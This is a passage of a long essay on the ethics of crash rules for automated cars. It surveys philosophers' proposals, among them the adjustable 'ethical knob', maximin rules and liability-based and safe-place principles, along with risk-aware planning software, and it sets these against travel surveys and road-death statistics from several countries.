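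The philosopher Roger Crisp discusses the proposal in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Tunnel Problem*. Crisp notes that Millar would not allow a setting that swerves only to avoid males, and sees little reason to suppose that no setting is right if some are plainly wrong. Crisp finds it simpler to say that a right answer exists but nobody knows it yet. This could still justify letting owners choose within limits. Crisp also offers an argument for making swerving the default. Many people think it wrong to drive on and kill the child, while few think it wrong for drivers to give up their own lives. A driver who wants to minimise the chance of doing wrong should therefore swerve, and other things equal, so should the car. The argument is weaker if the person in the road stepped out on purpose to make the car swerve.

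The most direct reply to Millar is in a reader's comment below Crisp's post. The reader argues that the medical comparison fails because the child is a second party. A patient who refuses chemotherapy is deciding about their own life, whereas the car's owner is more like a patient whom doctors invite to decide whether they or another patient should get an organ both need. The reader imagines the child carrying a transponder that negotiates with the car. The child's parents would then choose its setting, and they would certainly put the child first. The child still has an interest in the outcome without the transponder.

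This reply defeats Millar's argument for occupant-favouring settings, but it leaves some room for owners to favour people outside the car. An owner who accepts more risk to spare those people imposes no extra risk on them. The law could set the neutral rule as the minimum protection for people outside and let owners give them more, so the very old driver could still tell the car to save the child. Expected deaths might rise slightly, but the extra risk would fall on somebody who had chosen it. Everyone else in the car would also have to agree, which a child passenger could not do.

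The same reader warns that personal settings would probably extend beyond emergencies. Suppose manufacturers found that driving at 80% of the speed limit prevented almost all collisions with pedestrians and cyclists but made journeys take 25% longer. The reader expects that most owners would override the lower speed if they could.

### The Ethical Knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, described how a personal setting might work and how the law might treat it. Their simplest knob has three positions. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its occupants to save others. In impartial mode, it saves the greater number, with a default or a random choice for ties. In egoistic mode, it always saves its occupants. An owner could change the setting from trip to trip, for instance when a child was on board.

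Three positions are enough if the car knows who will die. Because it normally has only probabilities to go on, Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous knob. Its position, *x*, is the weight on an occupant's life, and the weight on the life of a person outside is

*y* = 1 − *x*.

The car multiplies each weight by the chance of death on that path and takes the path with the lower result. A knob position of *x* corresponds to an earlier weight *k* of *x*/(1 − *x*), so *x* = 0.5 is the neutral rule. In the main example, the occupant has a 0.5 chance of dying if the car swerves, and a person outside has a 0.9 chance of dying if it goes straight. With the knob at 0.6, swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and going straight scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves.

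| Knob position (*x*) | Weight (*k*) | Chance that swerving kills the occupant | Chance that going straight kills the person outside | Score for swerving | Score for going straight | The car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.45 | swerves |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.36 | swerves |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.27 | goes straight |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.28 | goes straight |
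| 0.95 | 19 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.095 | 0.05 | goes straight |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.0198 | 0.01 | goes straight |

Turning the knob from 0.6 to 0.7 reverses the decision, with the change occurring at about 0.64. In the fourth row, the knob stays at 0.6 but the chance that the person outside dies falls from 0.9 to 0.7, which also makes the car go straight. A neutral car would still swerve there, because its scores would be 0.25 for the occupant and 0.35 for the person outside. When more people are involved, the car multiplies each score by the number of people in that group. With four occupants and two people outside, the scores of 0.30 and 0.36 become 1.20 and 0.72, and the car goes straight.

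Contissa and colleagues worry about the last two rows. In the final one, the car kills somebody for certain to spare its occupant a 2% risk, although swerving would most probably have killed nobody. They doubt that such conduct would be lawful, and they leave the permitted degree of selfishness to each legal system. If the knob allowed an illegal setting, both the user and the manufacturer would be liable.

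Within those limits, they think the knob has a legal advantage over a fixed program. A human driver who stays on course to save their own life can plead necessity, even if several pedestrians die. A programmer, who is in no danger, may be unable to use that defence. On their analysis, no jurisdiction would accept a program that killed several people to save one occupant. With the knob, the person whose life is at stake makes the decision, so the defence may apply. The defence would remove only criminal liability, and the user might still owe compensation.

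One difficulty is that necessity excuses people partly because they act under immediate threat, and a person who sets the knob in the garage is under none. Contissa and colleagues accept that choosing in advance also removes the distinction between steering into somebody and failing to avoid them, which can excuse a driver. They therefore say that when only people outside the car are in danger, it must minimise deaths whatever the knob's setting. They keep the necessity defence because the user's own life is at stake and the user foresaw this, though courts might well disagree.

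They also propose using insurance to check selfishness, by making owners who choose egoistic settings pay higher premiums or accept more limited cover. In theory, this could correct the incentive that creates the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a car faces 1,000 conflicts a year, and in each one an egoistic setting lowers the owner's risk of death by one in a billion and raises somebody else's by four in a billion. If a death costs the insurer €5 million, the fair surcharge is €20 a year. The owner's annual risk falls by one in a million, which is worth €5 at the same valuation, so a calculating owner would reject the setting. But €20 is a small sum, and people who dread being killed by their own car might pay it. The surcharge would then compensate some bereaved families without saving many pedestrians.

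Contissa and colleagues still prefer the knob to compulsory neutrality because people may refuse to ride in cars that could sacrifice them. If those people kept driving themselves, a mandatory rule could cause more deaths than it prevented. This is a serious objection to Gogoll and Müller, who compare mandatory settings with personal ones and assume that the same people ride in automated cars under both.

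### Cars with no settings at all

Bracanović rejects personal and mandatory settings alike, and argues for cars that have no means of choosing one human life over another.

Bracanović argues against personal settings because they would mostly be selfish and would use other people without their consent. A customer and a pizza delivery driver agree to use each other, one to get a pizza and the other to earn a wage. But no one can presume that the driver also agrees to be run over to stop the customer's car from hitting a truck. Bracanović also objects to mandatory settings, because the state would then be using people without their consent and taking a moral decision away from them.

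Bracanović's more unusual argument is addressed to utilitarians, who might be expected to welcome a rule that minimises deaths. Most utilitarians reject killing one healthy hospital visitor to provide organs for five patients, arguing that the practice, once public, would spread fear and keep people away from hospitals. Bracanović thinks a mandatory setting would spread the same kind of fear to more people, since almost everyone uses the roads and few hospital visitors would ever match five patients.

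The comparison is weak on this point because the hospital visitor was in no danger until the doctors decided to take their organs, whereas people in traffic are already in danger, and a mandatory setting would lower that danger on average. Bracanović anticipates this objection and replies that organ-taking could also improve everyone's chances of survival and would still horrify people. That may be so, but we would have to ask or observe people to find out whether a crash rule would horrify them. Bracanović says the argument is meant to be conceptual and does not settle how people would react. But unless people would fear such a rule, a utilitarian has no reason to give up the lives it would save.

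Bracanović concedes that a mandatory setting would save the most lives, and ranks cars without settings second, ahead of selfish ones. To weigh the lives lost without one, Bracanović borrows an example from Bonnefon and colleagues, in which two companies sell cars that prevent 80% of deaths and differ only in how they divide the rest between passengers and pedestrians. Bracanović argues that even if cars with settings prevented the remaining 20%, this would not justify the moral damage. But the example gives no reason to think settings could prevent all of those deaths. They happen whichever company's car people buy, and a neutral rule would probably prevent only some of them.

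The proposal has a practical difficulty, because even a car without settings divides risk by its position in the lane. In an emergency, braking in a straight line would give the proposal a definite meaning. In ordinary driving, having no settings would mean that engineers decided how to divide risk while thinking about something else, such as comfort or keeping to the middle of the lane.

### Where the weight would go

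Some research software already has a place for such a weight. The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues calculates each road user's risk on a path by multiplying the probability of a collision by the expected harm. The harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends on speed, mass, the angle of impact and the part of the vehicle struck, with separate estimates for people enclosed in a vehicle and people who aren't. The planner rejects any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless every path does. It then gives each remaining path a penalty based on risk, comfort and progress, chooses the path with the lowest penalty, and repeats the process a moment later.

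The cost for risk combines four things:

- the average risk across all road users
- the average difference in risk between any two of them
- the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely
- a discount for road users who are responsible for the danger, such as those who break traffic rules.

A knob could act on the average by multiplying the occupants' risk by *k* before the software adds everything up. With *k* at 1 and no other terms, the planner would follow the neutral rule, but the other terms move it away from that rule. Suppose one path leaves the occupant with 1 unit of risk and a cyclist with 5, and another leaves them with 4 each. Under the neutral rule, the planner picks the first path because the total risk is 6 rather than 8. If it instead gives equal weight to the average and the difference, the first path scores 3 + 4 = 7 and the second scores 4 + 0 = 4, so it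 picks the second. Sharing risk more equally in this way can lead to more deaths because the total risk is higher.

The same is true of rules that protect whoever is worst off. Contissa and colleagues test one that Leben proposed in 2017. A car can go straight, with a 90% chance of killing one pedestrian, or swerve, with a 60% chance of killing each of three passers-by. Leben's rule requires the car to swerve, although this doubles expected deaths from 0.9 to 1.8. Contissa and colleagues find this counterintuitive, because a person equally likely to be any of the four would have a 45% chance of dying if the car swerved and 22.5% if it went straight.

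Geisslinger and colleagues tested their ethical planner, with equal weights, in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a selfish version that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard version that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, the car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish versions, but pedestrians and cyclists faced much less risk under the ethical one. In the simulated accidents, overall harm to other road users was similar under both versions, but there were few accidents to count. The researchers left the responsibility discount out of the test because the other road users could not react to the car. They declined to recommend weights, which they think should come from a social consensus, perhaps with some choice for individual users.

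Tolksdorf and colleagues object that this planner judges everyone's risk from the car's point of view. A driver with the car in their blind spot is in more danger than the car's sensor data indicate, because the driver cannot anticipate its movements. Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner therefore estimates how well others can predict the car's movements. It can minimise the car's own risk, other people's risk or the average of the two, which amounts to setting the knob at 1, 0 or 0.5.

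The simulations covered 683 scenarios, 547 of them at a T-junction and the rest at merges and on a highway. At the junction, the selfish car typically turned in front of an approaching vehicle, while the balanced and altruistic cars let it pass. The balanced setting raised the car's risk only modestly and lowered other people's by more. The altruistic setting had the highest total risk, because it put the car in considerable danger and did not consistently protect others much better than the balanced one. An owner who set the knob to full altruism might therefore achieve little by it. The other vehicles did not react to the car, and most of the scenarios were artificial.

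Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a driving system called EthicAR by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. The system earns rewards for good progress and must keep a measure of risk below a set limit. The ethical version counts everyone's risk, using three measures from Geisslinger's planner (the average, the difference and the greatest harm), while the selfish version counts only the car's own risk. They trained both versions on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, an operator of automated cars, and tested them on 75 new ones.

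| Risk limit | Car's own risk, selfish | Car's own risk, ethical | Others' risk, selfish | Others' risk, ethical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (strictest) | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.099 | 0.071 |
| 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.031 | 0.157 | 0.088 |
| 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.119 | 0.099 |

Other road users were safer with the ethical version at every limit, and the car itself was also safer with it at the two stricter limits. Li and Okhrin conclude that considerate driving also protects the car. If that held generally, there would be no prisoner's dilemma, because even a selfish owner would choose the ethical version.

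Relying on this result would be rash. Software that was perfect at minimising the car's own risk could not do worse at it than software with another aim, so the result must partly reflect how the two versions learned. Each had only to stay under the limit and could then pursue speed and progress, and the same limit may have been stricter for the ethical version, which adds up three measures. At the loosest limit, the conflict of interest returned. The ethical version added 0.006 to the car's risk and removed 0.020 from other people's, so people would gain from the rule only if their occupant share was below 77%. That figure is only a rough illustration, because results varied between scenes by far more than these differences.

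In one recorded scene, a cyclist was ahead of the car on a two-lane road with dense oncoming traffic. The ethical version of EthicAR stayed behind the cyclist, while three comparison systems tried to overtake. One of those systems lacked EthicAR's memory of recent movements. At the strictest limit, it exposed other road users to an average risk of 0.213 when trained to count everyone's risk, and 0.158 when trained to count only its own. A law that only specified which risks manufacturers must count could therefore fail to protect pedestrians, and a regulator would have to test how the cars drove.

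## Objections from fairness, rights and responsibility

Some critics would object to a neutral rule even if it left nearly everyone safer and the state could impose it on every car, because people do not usually decide whether one person may endanger another by working out who gains on average.

Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez defend collective interest in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?* They treat the choice of a rule for all cars as a political question, not a moral one. On their account, a moral question is about how far I should put other people's interests before my own, while a political question is about what we should do, given our ends and means. If a community's main end is to have fewer deaths, it has reason enough to adopt a rule that achieves this. But they let each community rank its own ends, and a community could rank fairness to pedestrians,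 or loyalty to car owners, above the number of deaths, so their view allows the self-interest argument without requiring anyone to accept it.

### Who brought the danger onto the road

A moving car can kill a pedestrian, who poses very little danger to the people inside it. Kauppinen's principle that people who create a danger should bear more of it rests on this difference, not on how many people gain or lose.

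In the central example, Jerry keeps his automated car in good order, but a freak fault sends it off the road towards Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can hit her or steer into a ravine with Jerry inside, and either is likely to be fatal. Jerry has done nothing wrong, but he chose to travel by car, should have known that this might endanger somebody, and could reasonably have done something else. Kauppinen thinks these facts make him slightly liable, meaning that he has lost some of his right not to be harmed in this situation. Janey has lost none of hers, so a programmer with no special tie to either of them should direct the risk to Jerry.

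Liability in this sense means that when a gamble goes wrong and someone must be harmed, it should be the person who took the gamble. It is not the same as blame, and Jerry does not deserve to be hurt. Because Jerry's liability is slight, Kauppinen suggests that the car could choose by lottery, perhaps with a four-in-five chance of steering into the ravine and a one-in-five chance of hitting Janey.

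Kauppinen's principle, like the self-interest argument, implies that cars should not favour their occupants, but it goes further. With one person on each side and equal risks, the neutral rule gives no reason to favour either, whereas Kauppinen's principle favours Janey. The lottery adds no expected deaths in that case, but it could if the risks were unequal. If the ravine had a 90% chance of killing Jerry and the car had a 30% chance of killing Janey, the car would hit Janey under the neutral rule, with 0.3 expected deaths. The same lottery, with its 80% chance of choosing the ravine, would give 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. Anyone who wants cars to favour pedestrians on grounds of responsibility has to say how many extra deaths they would accept for it.

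Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin deny that riders are responsible in the relevant way. They argue that the person whose car crashes did the same as every other rider and was simply unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck can remove blame without removing liability. Both positions have some merit. If all riders take the same gamble, it seems fair for all of them to share the losses. Insurance can spread the cost of a damaged car, but with deaths, riders can share only the risk beforehand, as they would under a rule that puts somewhat more risk on every occupant.

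Another reply is that some riders have made the roads safer. Bhargava and Berkey (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, argue that, under certain conditions, driving an ordinary car when one could ride in an automated one will become like driving drunk. Someone who gives up driving for that reason has reduced the danger to pedestrians, and might resent having to bear more of the remaining danger. But switching from a bicycle to an automated taxi adds to the danger. So whether a rider counts as bringing danger onto the road depends on how they would otherwise have travelled, which the car cannot determine.

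Pedestrians can be liable too. In another of Kauppinen's examples, three men racing home from a party jump over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver can spare them only by swerving onto a footpath and hitting a man on his way to work. Kauppinen thinks swerving would be wrong, because the three men created the danger. But if they were marathon runners whom misleading signs had sent off the closed course, they would not be responsible for the danger, so the driver should save the greater number and hit the one man.

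A car could treat these cases differently only if it could detect what the runners knew and intended, and Kauppinen doubts that this will be possible soon. One suggested compromise is for human drivers to take over in crowded areas, even though this would probably cause more accidents overall. Putting more of the risk on occupants by default is easier, because it is always clear who is inside the car.

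*Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) describes two criticisms that the philosopher John Harris made of the Moral Machine survey. Harris argued that society should settle matters of life and death through slow legal and moral deliberation, not gut reactions to cartoons, and that a car that targets some people in preference to others comes close to punishing them. The second criticism counts against software that would look for jaywalkers and steer towards them. It has less force against a publicly announced rule that gives occupants more of the risk, since they can take the rule into account before they get in.

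### People in safe places

Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, starts from where people are rather than what they have done. In this view, a car should brake if somebody is in its path, and swerve only if this puts nobody else at more than negligible risk, however many people are on each side. People on pavements, pedestrian crossings and traffic islands should be able to count on cars not being steered at them. More broadly, Lawlor counts people as being in a safe place unless they are somewhere they shouldn't be. This includes the rider of an automated car that is obeying the law.

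This rule sometimes protects pedestrians and sometimes occupants. In one case, a heavy truck appears in the path of a car carrying five people. If the car stays on course, there is a 90% chance of a collision, in which each occupant would have a 40% chance of dying. Each occupant therefore has a 36% risk of dying, or 1.8 expected deaths in total. If the car swerves towards the pavement, a pedestrian there has a 1% chance of dying. Lawlor says the car should not swerve. To get the same answer by weighing lives, the software would have to give the pedestrian's life at least 180 times the weight of an occupant's.

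In the other case, five of six pedestrians on a mountain road suddenly run off the pavement in front of a car carrying one person. The car can brake and kill the five, swerve onto the pavement and kill the sixth, or drive off a cliff and kill its occupant. Lawlor says it should brake. The pedestrian who stayed on the pavement and the person in the car are both where they are entitled to be, and neither should die because others left a safe place.

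Lawlor defends the answer in the truck case by comparing it with a milder version of the organ-taking case. The surgeon could save the five patients by performing a procedure on a healthy young man without his consent, with only a 1% chance of killing him. Most people think this would be wrong, although the young man's risk of death is the same as the pedestrian's. Lawlor accepts that the cases differ in other ways, but thinks opponents must show why those differences matter.

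Lawlor also challenges the self-interest argument directly. Even if cars that swerve to save the greater number make the average person safer, they may make a careful person less safe, because other people's recklessness can get that person killed. The mountain case shows how this can happen, if we leave the occupant aside and compare only the six pedestrians. Five of the six ran into the road, so the average person is safer if the car swerves onto the pavement. But someone who would be the one on the pavement in more than half of the incidents that involved them is worse off.

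This resembles the position of people who are inside a car in most of their conflicts, except that most adults can choose to be careful. If cars never swerve onto the pavement, these adults can protect themselves by staying on it, and have a reason to do so. As Lawlor says, this might even make the roads safer overall. It is a good reply to the self-interest argument where some people have been reckless, but it does little for young children, who cannot be relied on to stay on the pavement.

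In the truck case, however, self-interest favours swerving. Swerving saves each occupant from a 36% risk and exposes the pedestrian to a 1% risk. Anyone who would be in the car in more than about 3% of such incidents is therefore safer if cars swerve, which includes almost everyone who ever travels by car. Lawlor can still say that swerving is wrong, and that it isn't irrational to vote against one's own interest for moral reasons. But the case for protecting the pedestrian then rests on rights alone.

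Lawlor and Kauppinen would probably disagree about Millar's tunnel case, where the car must hit either the child or the wall. Kauppinen's reasoning implies that the car should by default favour the child, because the rider is slightly liable and the child is not. Lawlor's implies that the car should brake without swerving, because the rider is in a safe place and the child is in the road. They differ over whether people who take a lawful risk keep their full right not to be harmed if it goes wrong. Many countries require drivers, but not pedestrians, to carry insurance against injuring others, which suggests that the law already makes car users answerable for some of the danger. But paying for an injury is a much smaller burden than dying, so this only partly supports Kauppinen.

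Lawlor's rule also barely restricts ordinary driving, because it allows negligible risks, which Lawlor puts at far below 1% without giving an exact figure. In the earlier lane-position example, moving the car changed an occupant's risk on each pass by a few in a billion, which is surely negligible by this standard. An engineer could therefore follow Lawlor in emergencies and still use the neutral rule to decide how much room to leave a cyclist. The German ethics commission's protection for people uninvolved in a danger raises a similar question about where that limit should apply.

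### Loyalty to the customer

A carmaker might say that it owes more to its customers than to strangers. According to Nyholm, Mercedes representative Christoph von Hugo said at the 2016 Paris motor show that the company's automated cars would always put their owners first. There is a serious argument for this. Parents may save their own child before a stranger's, and lawyers argue for their clients. People who ride in an automated car have given up the means of protecting themselves, and they trust the manufacturer to do it for them.

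Kauppinen accepts that special obligations can sometimes outweigh liability, so that parents need not direct a danger towards their own child even if the child caused it. A human driver may also be morally allowed to refuse to steer into a ravine, since that is perhaps too much to demand of anyone. But this permission belongs to the person whose life is at stake, and the programmer's life is not. The demand on the rider is also smaller when the choice is made in advance, because the rider is then asked to accept a minute chance of dying for a stranger rather than almost certain death.

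Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, argues that selling somebody a car does not create a special obligation strong enough to justify endangering others. People rightly approve when firms make their products safer for customers, because most products can become safer without harming anyone else. Vehicles can be an exception. A large sport utility vehicle protects its occupants but does more damage to an ordinary car in a crash. Berkey suspects that people would think differently about selling such vehicles if they paid more attention to this. A customer can reasonably expect a firm to work hard for their safety, but the firm has no right to provide it by endangering other people.

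Berkey argues that cars should spread the risks of the road as equally as possible among everyone whom motor vehicles might harm, unless there is a compelling moral reason not to. Reducing the total harm is one such reason, even if some people cannot expect to benefit. The chapter is mainly about roads that automated cars share with ordinary ones. If automated cars are expensive at first and favour their occupants, they will shift danger from richer people onto poorer people who still drive themselves.

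In one of Berkey's examples, a bus with a human driver strays into an automated car's lane on a cliff road. If the car stays in its lane, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90% chance of going over the cliff and killing all 31 people on board. If the car drives into the cliff wall, its single occupant has a 10% chance of dying, and the bus has a 99% chance of continuing safely. Staying in the lane leads to about 28 expected deaths on the bus, while hitting the wall leads to about 0.4 in total, even if everyone on the bus dies in the remaining 1% of cases. If the occupant is safe in the lane, the car would stay there only if it were programmed to give that person's life more than 270 times the weight of anyone else's. The example therefore counts against always putting occupants first, but not against favouring them slightly.

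Berkey finds it plausible that people in vehicles should bear more of the danger than pedestrians and cyclists, because pedestrians endanger nobody just by using the road and cyclists endanger others much less than vehicles do. On this view, it may also be wrong for a car to swerve into one pedestrian to save several occupants. That is hard to reconcile with Berkey's view that reducing total harm comes before equality, since hitting one person to save several reduces the total. Responsibility for the danger would have to matter more than the number of lives, and Berkey does not defend that claim in detail.

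The concern about wealth may fade if automated travel becomes as cheap as driving. Berkey concedes that people who chose it could then claim some priority over people who insisted on driving themselves. Those who chose automated travel would have no such claim against pedestrians, who add less danger than either group.

Manufacturers can reply that even cars that favour their occupants could make everyone safer than they are now, and that customers may not buy any other kind. Berkey agrees that such cars would be better than no automated cars, if those were the only choices. But firms could explain to customers that automated cars are much safer overall, and Berkey expects that people who understood this would buy them without special protection. Moral argument cannot establish this prediction about buyers.

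Berkey also limits each firm's duty to not being the first to sell cars that systematically favour their occupants. Once one firm sells such cars, most customers will want them, so other firms would change little by holding back and are probably free to follow. A single breach can therefore release every other firm from the duty, and the first firm to break it may have the most to gain. Berkey doubts that many firms would comply, and would ideally have the law require cars to minimise harm, at least roughly. Such a law would also weaken the complaint about loyalty, because customers could hardly accuse a manufacturer of betraying them if every competitor had to follow the same rule.

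### People who cannot do without a car

A neutral rule could leave a small minority worse off, not only a majority as in the voting example. Some people have disabilities that keep them from walking or cycling near traffic, so they are inside the car in nearly all the conflicts they face between occupants and pedestrians. The self-interest argument gives them no reason to accept a neutral rule, however much it helps others. They also can't change their position, whereas a commuter who mostly travels by car could perhaps walk more.

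The burden on them would probably be small. In the lane-position example, the neutral rule added four in a billion to an occupant's risk on each pass, or four in a million over a thousand passes a year. Many disabled people also cross roads on foot or in a wheelchair, where the neutral rule makes them safer. Automated cars offer the most to people who cannot drive, which is a reason to have the cars but not to make them neutral, because these people would get the same mobility from cars that favoured them.

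The better reply is that a neutral rule does not treat disabled riders as less important. A rule that favours pedestrians because riders chose to create the danger would be unfair to disabled riders who had no reasonable alternative to the car. On Kauppinen's account, people are not liable for a danger if avoiding it would have required too great a sacrifice, so these riders keep their full rights, as do innocent pedestrians. When nobody is liable, Kauppinen would have the car minimise serious harm, which in a choice between lives is the neutral rule. Letting disabled riders' cars favour them would shift the burden onto pedestrians who are no more responsible for the danger than the riders are.

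### Protecting whoever is worst off

People who worry about minorities often turn to the political philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people choosing principles behind a veil of ignorance would make the worst-off position as good as possible. *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Leben, 2017) turns this maximin principle into a rule for cars. The software estimates each person's chance of surviving on each path, then takes the path where the lowest chance is highest. If two paths tie, it compares the next lowest chances, and if they tie all the way through, it chooses at random.

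Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) works through a case with one passenger and four pedestrians. The expected deaths in the last column follow from the survival chances.

| | Passenger's chance of surviving | Each pedestrian's chance of surviving | Lowest chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake and stay on course | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.81 |
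| Swerve into a wall | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.03 |

Under maximin, the car stays on course because the pedestrians would then have a 0.05 chance of survival, while the passenger would have only a 0.01 chance if the car swerved into the wall. Staying on course nearly quadruples the expected deaths. If these chances were reversed, the car would swerve. A difference of four percentage points, which could easily be an error in the software's estimate, determines whether one person or four will probably die.

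Philosophical Disquisitions sets out Leben's replies to the more obvious complaints. One complaint is that the rule seems to reward people for being fragile, since a cyclist without a helmet would be less likely to survive and so would get more protection. Leben replies that such emergencies are rare and that a helmet is useful in every other accident. Another complaint is that the verdict on the four pedestrians is counterintuitive. He replies that any rule a machine follows consistently will produce some counterintuitive verdicts, and that people who had no idea which of the five they would be might prefer maximin.

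The last reply matters most here, because Leben also appeals to self-interest. In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben (2019) argues that human moral intuitions evolved to make self-interested organisms cooperate, and that maximin is the best way to do this. Gogoll and Müller also start from self-interest but favour minimising total harm. Their argument is better in this example, for the reason Contissa and colleagues gave against Leben's rule. Someone equally likely to be any of the five people has a 76% chance of dying if the car stays on course and a 21% chance if it swerves.

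Keeling's criticism of Leben generalises this point. It relies on a standard assumption in rational choice theory that someone who prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C* should also prefer a gamble between *A* and *C* to a certainty of *B*, if the chance of *C* is small enough. Suppose *A* is a 99% chance of surviving, *B* is 2% and *C* is 1%. On one path, 999 people get *A* and one person gets *C*. On the other, all thousand get *B*. Behind the veil, the first path offers a 999-in-1,000 chance of getting *A*, and hardly anyone would turn it down. Maximin requires the second path, on which about 980 people die, to raise one person's chance of surviving from 1% to 2%.

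Keeling also questions the parallel with Rawls, whose principle is about goods that everybody needs, whatever their plans. Survival is clearly one of these, but it is less clear that a chance of survival is. If the car knew for certain who would live, Leben's own tie-breaking procedure would save the four pedestrians. The worst result on either path would be a death, so the software would set one death aside on each, leaving three more on the path that stays on course. The car would therefore save four people when it is certain of the outcome but only one when it is slightly unsure, which is strange.

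Maximin would not reliably help riders who depend on cars either. In Leben's software, the worst-off person is the one least likely to survive the collision, not the one with the fewest ways to travel. That person is often a pedestrian or cyclist, and the rule would then put the rider at greater risk. Someone who shares Rawls's concern for people's prospects over their whole lives might do better to compare risks over a year and protect the group at highest risk. We would need accident records to tell whether that group travels mainly by car or on foot.

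## Traffic records: who is exposed and who is hurt

The simplest version of the self-interest argument is that most citizens are mostly pedestrians or cyclists, so a rule that protects people outside cars mainly protects those citizens. The full argument doesn't depend on this, since even people who are in the car in more than half of their conflicts may gain from a neutral rule. The simple version is easier to check against official figures, which mostly contradict it in rich countries.

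### Trips, time and distance

It fails most clearly in the United States. Slides by FHWA, the federal highway agency, show that Americans in its 2022 travel survey made 87% of their trips by car, 7% on foot and 1% by bicycle. The share on foot was 10% in the 2017 survey, but some of the fall may come from the questionnaire. ACT's *How do Americans get to places besides their workplace?* notes that the 2022 survey did not explicitly prompt people to include walking and cycling trips, and a short walk is easy to forget. Even if the share on foot were still 10%, Americans would make the great majority of their trips by car.

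People in England walk much more. The Department for Transport's *National Travel Survey 2022* (2023) found that they made an average of 862 trips a year, 267 of them (31%) on foot. For 2024, the department's *National Travel Survey* (2025) gives averages of 922 trips, 6,082 miles and 362 hours of travel per person, with 18 minutes for a walk and 22 minutes for a trip as a car driver. If people still made 31% of their trips on foot in 2024, walking accounted for about 24% of their travel time and, at three miles an hour, about 4% of the distance.

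The measures give different results because a walk takes nearly as long as a drive but covers much less distance. One 100-mile drive adds as much distance as a month of daily three-mile walks. Distance is also the worst guide to conflicts with pedestrians, since many of the longest drives are on motorways, where people don't walk.

A single Belgian survey shows the same gap. The Brussels Times' *Despite cycling boom, Belgians still cling to their cars, new survey shows* reports that 13,613 adults took part between September 2024 and September 2025. The car was the main mode for 60% of their journeys, each counted from leaving home to returning, and for 78% of the kilometres. Walking accounted for 22% of journeys and cycling for 11%, but together only 8% of the distance. Counting only the main mode also leaves out the walk from a parking space to a shop, which may involve more traffic than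 the drive.

The Dutch make more than a quarter of their trips by bicycle, but they must cover most of the distance by car or public transport. CBS's *Mobility; per person, personal characteristics, travel purposes and regions*, a table from the Dutch statistics office, gives provisional averages for 2025 of 2.71 trips, 32.6 kilometres and 75 minutes per person per day. That is 12 kilometres a trip and 26 kilometres an hour, which is faster than most people can cycle. Comparisons with earlier years need care. *Mobiliteitsbeeld 2025* (2025), a Dutch government research report, used the 2023 travel survey because a change of method had left no reliable figures for 2024.

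In poorer countries, the simple version may well be closer to the truth. Low-income countries have just 1% of the world's motor vehicles, according to the Pan American Health Organization release *Despite notable progress, road safety remains urgent global issue*. With so few vehicles, most people there must rarely travel by car. But many ride motorcycles or crowded minibuses, so they are not necessarily mostly on foot or on bicycles.

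### From travel to conflicts

None of these shares is the occupant share, and the difference can be large. Suppose someone's travel diary records an hour a day in cars and 15 minutes on foot. If conflicts are equally frequent per minute in both, this person's occupant share is 80%. With the same diary, the share falls to 29% if the walk crosses busy streets and has ten times as many conflicts per minute as the drive, and rises to 98% if the walk is through a park and has a tenth as many.

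Measuring the occupant share would take two kinds of data. Logs from automated cars could show how often, on each type of street, the software had to choose between a path safer for its occupants and one safer for somebody outside. Volunteers could carry phones that recorded how long they spent on each type of street, and whether they were in a car, on foot or on a bicycle. Combining the two would give an estimate of each volunteer's occupant share. An average would not be useful, because in one-to-one conflicts it is always one half. The logs belong to the companies, which would also need to agree on what counts as a conflict.

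### Deaths by type of road user

Death counts look more favourable to the self-interest argument. Road crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, according to WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). More than half of those killed were not in a car, and nearly a third were motorcyclists. PAHO's release gives a fuller breakdown from 2021 data.

| Type of road user | Share of the world's road deaths |
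|---|---|
| Occupants of cars and other light four-wheeled vehicles | 30% |
| Pedestrians | 23% |
| Riders of motorcycles and other powered two- and three-wheelers | 21% |
| Cyclists | 6% |
| Users of e-scooters and similar devices | 3% |

Pedestrians and cyclists together made up 29%, almost the same share as car occupants. The motorcyclists' share rose from 21% to nearly a third, but this may partly reflect new estimates, since many countries keep incomplete records.

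The share of road deaths who are pedestrians varies greatly between countries. The Eastleigh Voice's *Pedestrians top road fatalities as Kenya records 2,150 deaths in 2026* (2026) attributes its figures to the head of Kenya's transport safety authority, who said that the 2,150 people killed so far that year included around 836 pedestrians and 188 drivers. Pedestrians were thus 39% of the dead and drivers 9%, though the figure for drivers excludes passengers. In the Netherlands, 281 cyclists and 59 pedestrians died in 2025, according to the statistics office figures in DutchNews.nl's *Traffic deaths peak, sharp rise among elderly male cyclists* (2026). In the United States, pedestrians are somewhat under a fifth of the people killed, although Americans make only 7% of their trips on foot.

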